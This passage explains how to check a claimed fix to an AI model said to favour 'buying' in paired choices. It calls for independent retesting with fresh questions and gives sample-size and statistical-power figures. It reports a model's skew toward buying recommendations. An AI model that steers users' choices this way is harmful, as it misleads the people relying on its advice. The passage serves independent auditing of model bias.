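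Finally, someone other than the developer has to repeat the test after the repair, with new questions as well as the original ones, in case the developer has fixed only the examples in the complaint. The retest also has to be large enough. Suppose the company says it has corrected the preference for buying, and buying then wins 12 of 20 new pairs instead of 16. A difference at least that big would occur about 30 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 80 to 60 per cent, the man would need about 80 pairs before the repair and another 80 after it. He can collect the first set only while the company still offers the old model.
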